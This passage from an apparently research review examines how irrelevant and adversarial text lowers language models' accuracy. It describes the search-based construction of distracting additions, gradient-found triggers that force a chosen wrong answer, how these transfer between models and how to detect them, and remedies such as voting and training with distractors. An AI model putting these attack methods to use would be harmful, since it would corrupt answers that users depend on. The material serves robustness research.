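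The search builds a tree of altered questions. At each step, a model writes one addition for every wrong option, designed to make that option tempting. The target model then answers each altered question five times. If $r$ is the share of correct answers and depth is the number of steps from the original question, the altered question has the value

$$\frac{e^{2/r}}{\text{depth}} .$$

The search continues from the question with the highest value. The term $e^{2/r}$ is about 22,000 when one of five answers is correct and about 7 when all five are, so the search nearly always builds on text that already causes errors. If all five answers are wrong, the altered question goes into the final collection. Additions accumulate along a branch, and an altered question may grow to ten times its original length.

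Huang and colleagues compared the results with two simpler methods. One made the question longer without changing its content. The other asked a model once for distracting text and used whatever it wrote. The table shows the average accuracy of seven models and the individual accuracy of two of them.

| Question | Seven models | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3% | 89.0% | 87.9% |
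| Longer, same content | 75.7% | 72.7% | 83.8% |
| Distracting text, no search | 77.4% | 76.0% | 82.0% |
| Distracting text, after search | 32.3% | 18.5% | 49.5% |

Without a search, the distracting text did no more harm than wordier phrasing. The search raised the average loss from 6.9 to 52.0 points.

Not all of that difference comes from better distractors. The final collection keeps only altered questions that the target model failed five times out of five. When the researchers ran the search on four models without first filtering out difficult targets, it succeeded on 53% to 59% of questions. The remaining questions don't count in the final accuracy. The printed algorithm also adds a question to the collection if the model fails it five times without any added text. If the researchers followed that step, some of the "distracted" questions were too hard for the model even without a distractor.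 The text found by the search could also be much longer than the text used in the simpler methods, which a different model wrote.

Chance also affects which questions the search collects. GPT-4o-mini got 18.5% of the collected questions right when it answered them again, although it had failed each one five times during the search. A model that gets a question right 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row. Huang and colleagues were therefore right to report the results of the second test. They also noticed that GPT-4o-mini did worse on its own collection than on one made with GPT-4o as the target (18.5% against 23.5%), and concluded that a model is more aware of its own weaknesses. A simpler explanation is that its own collection contains only questions it had already failed.

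### Designing a fair comparison

The loss from an attack has two parts. Let $e_0$ be the error rate on the original questions, $e_U$ the rate with unselected text from the same source, and $e_S$ the rate with selected text on a fresh test. Then

$$e_S-e_0=(e_U-e_0)+(e_S-e_U).$$

The first bracket measures the effect of that kind of text, and the second measures the effect of selection. For Jia and Liang's sixteen models, these effects are 28.8 and 10.2 points. For Huang and colleagues, they are 6.9 and 45.1 points, though the second figure also includes differences in length, writer and choice of questions. The split depends on how damaging the text is before selection and how many attempts the search makes. Jia and Liang's sentences already imitated an answer, and there were at most five to choose from.

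Kukreja and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a distracting sentence. For each question, their main experiments used whichever sentence from a pool of short, irrelevant ones did the most damage. They also tried a random sentence, one of median harmfulness, and a single fixed sentence for all questions. Stronger selection did more damage, but the same components inside the model produced it. At least in that experiment, an attack exaggerated the effect of ordinary text instead of producing a different one.

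A test builder who wants to compare attacks with ordinary distractors could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the questions and models in advance, and keep every question in the results, including those for which the search finds nothing.
2. Prepare five versions of each question: unaltered, with neutral filler, with a random sentence from real documents, with an unselected sentence from the attacking model, and with a sentence selected by search. Match all the additions for length and position.
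3. Give every condition the same number of attempts. If the search may test 20 additions per question, test 20 random sentences as well, and run the unaltered question 20 times.
4. Have people check samples from every condition without knowing which is which.
5. Test the selected text again with fresh answers. If it is a trigger, use fresh questions too.
6. Report the average error per attempt and the share of questions with at least one error, along with the number of attempts.

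Suppose 12% of questions produce at least one error in 20 plain runs, 20% in 20 runs with random sentences added, and 35% in 20 attempts by an attacking model. Repetition accounts for 12 percentage points of the 35, random text adds 8, and the attacker adds the remaining 15. Readers can't separate these contributions if a paper reports only the 35%.

The human check matters more for the attack than for the other conditions, because a search that keeps every apparent error will also keep questions whose correct answer has changed. CatAttack's 40% figure illustrates this problem, which a tester who checked only the random sentences would miss.

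No study discussed here meets all of these conditions. Jia and Liang come closest, since they compared selected and unselected sentences on the same questions, but they didn't test neutral filler and their models are long obsolete. *Lost in the Noise* compares several kinds of ordinary text on more recent models but includes no text selected by a search for causing failures. Rajeev and colleagues tested no random sentences, so their results don't show whether the fact about cats causes more errors than a fact about another animal would.

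### Frequency and severity

A fair test measures how much each kind of text raises the error rate when it appears in a prompt. The number of errors in practice also depends on how often the text appears. Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day. If 30,000 of them contain ordinary distractors that raise the error rate by one percentage point, the service makes 300 extra errors. If 100 contain an attack that raises the rate by 40 points, the service makes 40 extra errors. A developer who looked only at the size of the effect would wrongly prioritize the attack, unless its 40 errors were much more harmful.

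An attacker can choose which prompts to corrupt and sometimes what the wrong answer will be. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues tried to make a reading model answer "january 2014" to questions that begin with "when", whatever the passage said. They put a trigger, a string of words that included the chosen answer, in front of the passage. Triggers for "who", "when" and "where" questions produced exactly the chosen answer nearly half the time. Adding only the chosen answer worked much less often, so the other words in the trigger accounted for much of the effect. An ordinary distractor can also suggest a particular wrong answer, but nobody has chosen that answer for a purpose.

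### Transfer between models

An attack is more useful if it works on models other than the one used to build it. Sentences with a misleading meaning seem to transfer better than strings tuned to one model. In Jia and Liang's experiment, a sentence selected against one model harmed the others more than a random sentence, while the ten-word gibberish was less harmful. Huang and colleagues found that for any two models, about 82% of questions were vulnerable in both or resistant in both, compared with roughly half expected by chance. But pseudo-words affected almost unrelated sets of questions in different models.

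An attack is usually weaker on models other than the one it targeted. When Huang and colleagues targeted GPT-4o-mini on a larger set of questions, its accuracy fell by an average of 57 points across the four datasets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 32 points on the same altered questions. In CatAttack, 20% of the additions that caused errors in DeepSeek V3 also caused errors in R1, and about 50% caused errors in the distilled model.

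Gradient-based triggers don't transfer reliably between models. One trigger for "who" questions produced the attacker's answer 48.3% of the time on the model used to find it, but only 4.2% to 21.9% of the time on three others. A trigger for "why" questions worked more often on one of the other models (49.7%) than on the model used to find it (31.6%). Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, also found inconsistent transfer among 13 open models, though their triggers were meant to produce unsafe replies, not wrong answers. A tester can't assume that a published trigger will work on a new model, or that a model that resists it would also resist a trigger made for that model.

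### Detecting an attack

Gradient-based triggers are fairly easy to spot because they are usually nonsense, such as "zoning tapping fiennes" at the start of a film review. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes this to the algorithm replacing each token separately, and notes that later methods generate the whole phrase at once to make it more sensible. Longer nonsense triggers can reduce accuracy more, but they are also easier to notice. The accuracy of Wallace and colleagues' model on positive reviews fell to 46% with one word added in front and to 13% with ten.

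A filter that rejects improbable text would catch many such strings but not the fact about cats or the sentences about rainy cities. It would also reject some harmless prompts, such as those with typing errors, product codes or badly copied tables. Repetition may be a better clue to a reusable trigger. If the same remark about cats appears at the end of hundreds of unrelated maths problems, somebody is probably adding it deliberately. Neither method helps against text written for a single question, because it reads like ordinary prose and appears only once.

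## Why models are distracted and what reduces the errors

A filter can block some attacks, but it does not stop ordinary remarks from misleading a model. Researchers have suggested several causes for these errors. In some experiments they changed the suspected cause and measured the result, while in others they found only that it was correlated with the errors.

### Training problems with nothing to ignore

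Shi and colleagues pointed out that most benchmark problems contain no unnecessary information, so a model trained on similar problems could learn to use every number. This is hard to check in commercial models because their developers rarely publish the training data.

Yang and colleagues therefore trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 generated problems each. Each copy's training problems had no distractors, a few, a moderate number, many, or a mixture of these levels. The table gives the copies' step accuracy, which requires every equation in a solution to be right. The training problems had up to 15 steps, and the last column shows results on longer ones.

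| Distractors in training | Test without distractors | Test with distractors | Longer problems with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 13.2% |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% | 6.9% |
| Moderate | 69.4% | 65.8% | 7.2% |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% | 18.6% |
| Mixture | 78.1% | 73.2% | 15.3% |

Distractors lowered step accuracy by 46 points for the copy trained on clean problems, but by only about 4 points for the copy trained with many distractors. The copies differed only in their training problems, so the training must have caused the difference. No other proposed cause has such direct support, although the experiment covers one tiny model and one artificial kind of problem. The 46-point drop may also be overstated, because step accuracy probably counts a harmless extra quantity as an error. The copies trained with few or a moderate number of distractors did worse than the copy trained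 on clean problems, both on problems without distractors and on the longer problems, for unclear reasons.

Large models may have learned a related habit of recognising a famous puzzle and applying its known solution. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested this with trivial questions worded like well-known paradoxes. In one, a room of n people has a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and the model has to state how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. The models typically named the paradox and then tried a complicated solution. Accuracy tended to rise when the researchers added more distractors, most clearly for OpenAI's o3, presumably because the extra text made the puzzle harder to recognise. This supports the idea of a learned habit, but the extra text may also have had other effects. The rooms question is also odd enough that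 a person might suspect a misprint.

Later stages of training also seem to make models less stable. Zhang and colleagues studied Olmo 3, an open model with released versions from each stage of training. Its instability grew during the initial training on text, rose sharply after training on example answers, and rose again after training on preferences between answers. Two other models also became less stable after such post-training. In one, Qwen3.5-9B, instability rose from 3.7 to 6.3 points while accuracy barely changed (72.5% to 73.8%), so having more correct answers to lose doesn't fully explain the rise. But post-training combines many kinds of data and methods, and the comparison doesn't show which is responsible.

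Zhang and colleagues also compared versions of Olmo 3 given different data midway through training. Instability was higher with question-answering data (6.5 points) than with maths and code (5.2). The starting version had an instability of 5.0, but it scored 25.4% on a test with four options, which is no better than guessing. A model that is guessing has little accuracy to lose to distraction, so 5.0 is a poor baseline.

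### Attention to the distractor

When a language model computes the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that controls how much that token contributes. *Lost in the Noise* measured attention in Qwen3-4B-Thinking on questions from Gema and colleagues' dataset. A typical question says that you have a cat and a dog, adds a distractor about the probability that they weigh certain amounts, and asks how many animals you have. The model gave far more attention to the distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

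Wrong answers are correlated with more attention to distractors, but the cause could run either way. Attention to a distractor may lead the model into an irrelevant calculation, but a model that has already begun such a calculation has to attend to the numbers in it. The number of distractors could also explain the correlation. Each question contains one to five, and if the errors came mostly from questions with more of them, wrong answers would show more attention to distractors simply because there was more distracting text. Comparing only questions with the same number of distractors would rule this out. To show that attention causes the errors, researchers would have to reduce the attention weights on the distractors while the model runs and see whether it then answers correctly.

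Another explanation is that models tend to repeat words from the prompt, whatever the words mean. This could explain errors such as answering 175 after a suggestion that the answer might be around 175. But Zhang and colleagues point out that pseudo-words share almost nothing with the question or its answer and still change models' responses, so copying can't be the only cause.

Their analysis of the errors suggests that pseudo-words disrupt whatever kind of work a question requires. They took the questions on which GPT-5.4's accuracy had changed by more than 20 points and had another model classify the mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, where many questions require calculation, 61.6% of the new mistakes were calculation errors. On SimpleQA, which asks factual questions, 96.0% were factual errors. In GSM-IC, by contrast, models often used the number from the distracting sentence. Pseudo-words and distracting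 sentences may cause two different kinds of failure, although both are called distraction.

### Uncertainty about the question

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4's uncertainty about a question correlated modestly (0.21) with how much its accuracy changed, but barely with whether accuracy rose or fell.

Such a correlation could arise for a trivial reason, because an uncertain question has more room to move. Suppose irrelevant text shifts the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount $\eta$ on every question. If $s$ is the chance of a correct answer, it changes by roughly

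$$\Delta \approx \eta\, s(1-s).$$

With $\eta=-0.19$, accuracy falls by 4.8 percentage points on a question that the model gets right half the time, but by only 0.9 points on one that it gets right 95% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring the changes in log-odds instead of probability, which removes the differences in how much room each value has to change. The correlation was still 0.21. They also simulated data in which every question received the same shift of −0.19. Their method gave correlations between −0.02 and 0.04 on the simulated data, so it does not produce 0.21 from a uniform shift.

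Models seem more sensitive to irrelevant text on questions they are uncertain about, but the uncertainty may not be the cause. A third factor, such as a fact the model learned poorly, could produce both the uncertainty and the sensitivity. Researchers could test this by making the model more certain, for instance with a helpful hint, and checking whether the same irrelevant text then has less effect. For now, uncertainty is mainly useful for deciding which questions to run more often.

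### Less checking of answers

Irrelevant text can also make a model stop reasoning too soon. When *Reasoning Shift* put extracts from Shakespeare before difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b's average reasoning length fell from 10,762 to 3,711 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Most of the missing reasoning would have come after the model found an answer. On easier maths problems, Qwen3-32B's reasoning became 12.4% shorter up to the first candidate answer and 36.1% shorter after it.

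To separate cause from correlation, the researchers then took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had nearly finished, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model write that part again with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. The problem and the reasoning so far were identical each time. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text, 26% with 128 added tokens, and 46% with 16,000. The word "wait", which often introduces a check, appeared in 11% of the rewritten passages with no added text and 5% of those with 16,000 added tokens.

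The added text therefore caused the model to stop earlier, but this doesn't show that stopping earlier caused the wrong answers. When Gemini 3 Flash Preview was given the science questions after solving another problem in the same conversation, it wrote 74% fewer reasoning tokens, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. Much of the checking it left out was evidently unnecessary. Irrelevant text reduced accuracy mainly on medium and hard maths problems, where checking is more likely to catch an error.

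### Does more reasoning help?

If distracted models check too little, more reasoning should help. Studies of this have conflicting results, partly because they use different distractors and partly because only some of them set the amount of reasoning. The others only observed it, or compared models with different training. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared differently trained models that answer questions about images.

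| Study | Distractors | How reasoning varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pseudo-words | Set by effort level or instruction | More reasoning partly reduced instability |
| Zheng and colleagues | Rules resembling the real ones | Turned on or off | Reasoning greatly reduced the losses |
| Gema and colleagues | Maths statements around a counting question | Set by a requested budget | Claude Opus 4 got worse; o3 and DeepSeek R1 did not |
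| Gema and colleagues | The same | Observed | Opus 4 and R1 did worse in longer attempts; o3 slightly worse |
| *Lost in the Noise* | Hard negatives | Observed | Longer attempts were less accurate |
| Sun and colleagues | Irrelevant details added to images | Compared models with and without reasoning training | Models with the training lost more |

Both studies that observed answer length collected five answers to each question, sorted them by length, and compared accuracy at each rank, from shortest to longest. Each rank includes one answer to every question, so the lower accuracy of longer answers can't be due to harder questions getting longer answers. But the errors may cause the extra length, because a model may write more after it has already made a mistake.

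On the counting questions with five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was about 70% in its shortest attempts and 30% in its longest. When Gema and colleagues asked it to reason for longer, they saw no such decline. The decline with hard negatives in *Lost in the Noise* might also disappear if researchers set the reasoning length.

Claude Opus 4 is a stronger case, because its accuracy fell even when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. It counted almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer, and to about 80% when the distractors were pieces of Python code. The control was loose, since asking for more reasoning lengthened it only modestly. The test also favours quick answers, because the correct answer is always 2 and is obvious, so extra reasoning could hardly help and could easily do harm. On GSM-IC, where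 the problems need some working out, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning.

More reasoning helped on questions that require it. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. The gain was smaller on SimpleQA's factual questions, where worst-tail degradation fell from 11.8 to 7.6, probably because reasoning can't supply a fact the model can't recall. For GPT-5.4, switching from no reasoning to the lowest setting brought most of the benefit, and going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. At the high setting, nearly all the new calculation errors disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

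Pseudo-words give a model nothing to reason about, which might explain why reasoning did no harm there. But in Zheng and colleagues' logic problems, reasoning still helped even though the distractors closely resembled the real rules, so similar-looking distractors are not enough to make reasoning harmful. Whether the question needs reasoning seems more important, and the amount of reasoning may be too. GPT-5.4 wrote an average of only 486 reasoning tokens per question at its high setting on MMLU-Pro, whereas Gema and colleagues asked some models to use thousands.

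In the image study, Sun and colleagues added a true but irrelevant detail to each of 506 images, and people checked that the correct answer stayed the same. The study didn't vary the length of reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL kept 92.1% of its original accuracy, while five models that other developers had made by training it to reason kept between 84.4% and 90.3%. A reasoning version of Qwen3-VL kept 95.3%, compared with 98.6% for the ordinary version. The reasoning model kept less of its accuracy in all six comparisons, but five share one baseline, so an unusually good result for Qwen2.5-VL would skew all five. The extra training may also have done other damage. One of the five, R1-OneVision, was less accurate than Qwen2.5-VL even on the unaltered images (71.9% against 80.0%).

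Five of the six reasoning models also mentioned the distracting detail more often than the model they were compared with. Qwen2.5-VL mentioned it in 19.0% of its answers, and four of the five models derived from it did so in 21.9% to 31.4%. The fifth, Vision-R1, matched Qwen2.5-VL at 19.0%. Sun and colleagues put more weight on harmful mentions, those in wrong answers, which made up 8.9% of all answers for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.1% for Vision-R1. Vision-R1's figure is higher because it gave more wrong answers. Among wrong answers alone, it mentioned the detail slightly less often than Qwen2.5-VL (32.6% against 33.8%). A mention is also weak evidence that the detail caused an error, since a model may mention a detail only to dismiss it.

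A fairer test would set the amount of reasoning and compare questions with and without the distractor at each level. If $A_0(r)$ and $A_D(r)$ are the two accuracies when the model uses an amount $r$ of reasoning, the loss due to the distractor is

$$L(r)=A_0(r)-A_D(r).$$

Accuracy with the distractor can fall as $r$ grows while $L(r)$ stays the same, because longer attempts are sometimes less accurate even without a distractor. *Lost in the Noise* found this on two of its benchmarks.

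### Instructions, examples and votes

The simplest remedies leave the model unchanged. In 2023, Shi and colleagues tried several on GSM-IC: adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, putting a distractor in the worked example before the question, and sampling 20 answers and taking the most common one. The table gives the results for code-davinci-002, which scored 95.0% on the original problems with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

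| Method | Micro accuracy | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 72.4% | 6.0% |
| With a distractor in the example | 76.8% | 14.0% |
| With the instruction | 77.8% | 15.0% |
| With both | 78.1% | 17.0% |
| With a vote over 20 answers | 88.1% | 30.0% |
| Least-to-most prompting with a vote | 93.4% | 45.0% |

The instruction and the example probably help in the same way, since using both was hardly better than using one. An instruction that only told the model to solve school maths problems had no significant effect, so the improvement came from the words about irrelevant information. When Shi and colleagues gave a similar instruction with questions about real football reports, accuracy rose by only 1.0 to 2.6 points. Eight examples of ignoring irrelevant clauses did not help the two small models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested on GSM-NoOp.

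Voting over 20 answers worked much better, shrinking the gap between original and distracted problems from 22.6 to 7.9 points. Nearly all of the benefit came on the distracted versions, since accuracy on the original problems rose by only one point, to 96.0%. Voting helps when errors vary between attempts, but not when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. If the model had a 72% chance of answering each distracted problem correctly, a vote over 20 answers would be right about 98% of the time. Actual accuracy on the distracted versions was 88.1%, which suggests that the distractor repeatedly led to the same wrong answer on some of them. The correct answer appeared at least once among the 20 for 99.7% of the problems, so a better way of choosing among the answers could in principle recover nearly all the losses. Voting also takes about 20 times as much computation per question.

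### Training with distractors and guided search

Clean training problems can make a model distractible, so one remedy is to add distractors to them. For Yang and colleagues' small model, training with many distractors worked best in every test and did not lower accuracy on clean problems. It beat training on a more varied mixture, which suggests that the number of distractors mattered more than variety. Updating the whole model also made it more robust than using LoRA, a method that needs less compute and trains only a small set of added weights.

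The researchers then added a search that runs while the model answers. The model proposes several next steps, a second model scores each partial solution, and the search continues from the highest-scoring ones. They trained the scoring model on correct solutions and on solutions to which they had added irrelevant quantities or arithmetic mistakes.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, without search | With search | Longer problems, without search | With search |
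|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 36.4% | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Few | 64.8% | 66.1% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Moderate | 65.8% | 70.1% | 7.2% | 13.5% |
| Many | 78.0% | 79.5% | 18.6% | 24.2% |
| Mixture | 73.2% | 75.8% | 15.3% | 19.1% |

The largest gain from the search, 6.29 points, was on longer problems for the copy trained with a moderate number of distractors. Even with the search, that copy did worse than the one trained with many distractors did without it. The search also barely helped the copy trained on clean problems, so it can't replace good training. The longer problems, which Yang and colleagues call "out-of-distribution", differ from the training problems mainly in length, so the results don't show whether the method works on other kinds of distractors.

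### Rewarding the useful passage

*Lost in the Noise* compares several remedies on the same benchmark, including prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The training set contains questions alone, with a helpful hint, with distractors, and with both.

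The usual reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn it by remembering or guessing the answer without finding the useful information in the prompt. The researchers added a second reward for finding that information. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the information it identifies as useful into a marked section. It earns the second reward if a judge model finds that this section matches the true hint.

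The table shows results with hard negatives, as harmonic means over the eleven datasets.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for the answer only | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for the answer and the useful passage | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

The combined reward had the best average for all three models, and the same was true with random documents and random chats. For the two smaller models, most of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself, and the second reward added about two points. For the largest model, the second reward accounted for about three quarters of the gain, but the whole gain was only 2.8 points and the paper gives no margin of error. The share of reasoning that followed a distractor also fell during training, which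 suggests the reward worked as intended.

Some of the reported gains are overstated. With random documents, the paper reports an average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B under the combined reward, a rise of 55%, but the eleven scores listed beside it have a harmonic mean of 44.6, a rise of 25%. The fourfold increase for R1-Distill-Llama-8B depends on the use of the harmonic mean, which is very sensitive to low scores. The model's score on the shop task rose from 0.8 to 7.2, while its ordinary average across tasks rose from 26.8 to 42.4, which is still a large improvement.

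The starting scores for the two Qwen models are also uncertain. The paper's main results list an average of 32.7 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking with hard negatives, not 24.6. If both figures describe the same model, the combined reward raised its score by less than one point. The main results list 35.0 for the 30-billion-parameter model, which is lower than its starting score in the table and would make its gain larger than the table shows.

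Fine-tuning lowered the scores of both Qwen models, although similar training had worked well for Yang and colleagues, who taught a small model one narrow kind of problem and tested it on the same kind. The models in *Lost in the Noise* could already reason about many subjects, and the researchers think fine-tuning made them lose some of this ability. *Reasoning Shift* also reports that prompting and fine-tuning did little to make models robust to irrelevant text.

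### Deleting text before the model answers

Instead of teaching a model to ignore irrelevant text, a developer could remove it first. The danger is that the filter will delete something the model needs. Suppose a filter removes all the distractors but also deletes necessary information from a share $x$ of the questions. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy on clean questions, $A_D$ the accuracy with distractors, and $A_M$ the accuracy when necessary information is missing. The filter improves accuracy only if

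$$x < \frac{A_0-A_D}{A_0-A_M}.$$

On GSM-IC, code-davinci-002 had an accuracy of 95.0% without distractors ($A_0$) and 72.4% with them ($A_D$). If the model never solved a problem with missing information, a filter could delete necessary information from up to 24% of the questions before accuracy fell below what it was without the filter. With a strong model, the filter can make far fewer mistakes. On the logic problems of Zheng and colleagues, twenty distractors lowered Gemini-3.1-Pro's accuracy from 99.7% to 98.8%. If the model scored 33% when a necessary rule was missing, about what guessing would give, a filter that deleted such a rule in more than 1.4% of problems would lower accuracy overall.

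Real filters also leave some distractors behind, which lowers the limit further. Gao and colleagues found that removing hard negatives had a special benefit only when almost all of them were gone. The text that most needs removing also looks the most relevant, so it's the hardest to tell apart from the evidence.

*Lost in the Noise* tested three methods of "context engineering", which use a model to refine the instructions or to keep notes for later questions. None made much difference. According to the paper, these methods often removed only some of the distracting material and sometimes discarded information that the task required. Because the methods do more than delete text, the results don't isolate the effect of filtering. A better test would record how often a filter deletes a passage that the answer depends on. It would also run the filter on questions without distracting material,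 to measure the harm it does when there is nothing to remove.

Rearranging the prompt avoids the risk that comes with deleting text. In *Lost in the Noise*, unrelated chats did the most damage when they came after the question, partly because models tended to answer the last message. The paper recommends putting the question at the end, although it also reports some loss in performance when documents came before the question.

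### Training on attacks

None of these experiments shows whether training on crafted attacks protects a model from ordinary distractors, or the reverse. The closest evidence comes from training a model with one number of distractors and testing it with another. On problems of up to 15 steps, the copy of the model that Yang and colleagues trained with many distractors scored 78.4% when the test had few and 76.3% when it had many. The copy trained with few scored 67.2% and 60.6% on the same tests. Training on harder material carried over well to easier material, but the harder material was still ordinary distracting text, because nobody had chosen it by watching a model fail.

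Training on attacks might carry over less well to ordinary questions. An attack such as "zoning tapping fiennes" looks nothing like normal writing, and a model could learn to ignore odd strings without getting better at judging relevance. Training on readable attacks that resemble ordinary remarks seems more promising. Training on ordinary distractors could make many attacks fail, but an attacker can then search for new wording that works on the retrained model. Testing that model only on old attacks would therefore make it look safer than it is.

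More reasoning may help against both distracting wording and crafted attacks. Gema and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and colleagues, who found that models generally resisted attacks better when they could reason for longer, although some got stuck in unproductive loops.

To test transfer directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on clean questions, a second on questions with randomly chosen distractors and a third on questions with attacks. The second and third copies would get the same questions and the same amount of added text. The researchers would then test all three on new ordinary distractors and on attacks from a fresh search against each copy. The test should also include questions in which the added sentence changes the answer, because otherwise a copy that had merely learned to skip every added sentence would get the highest score.
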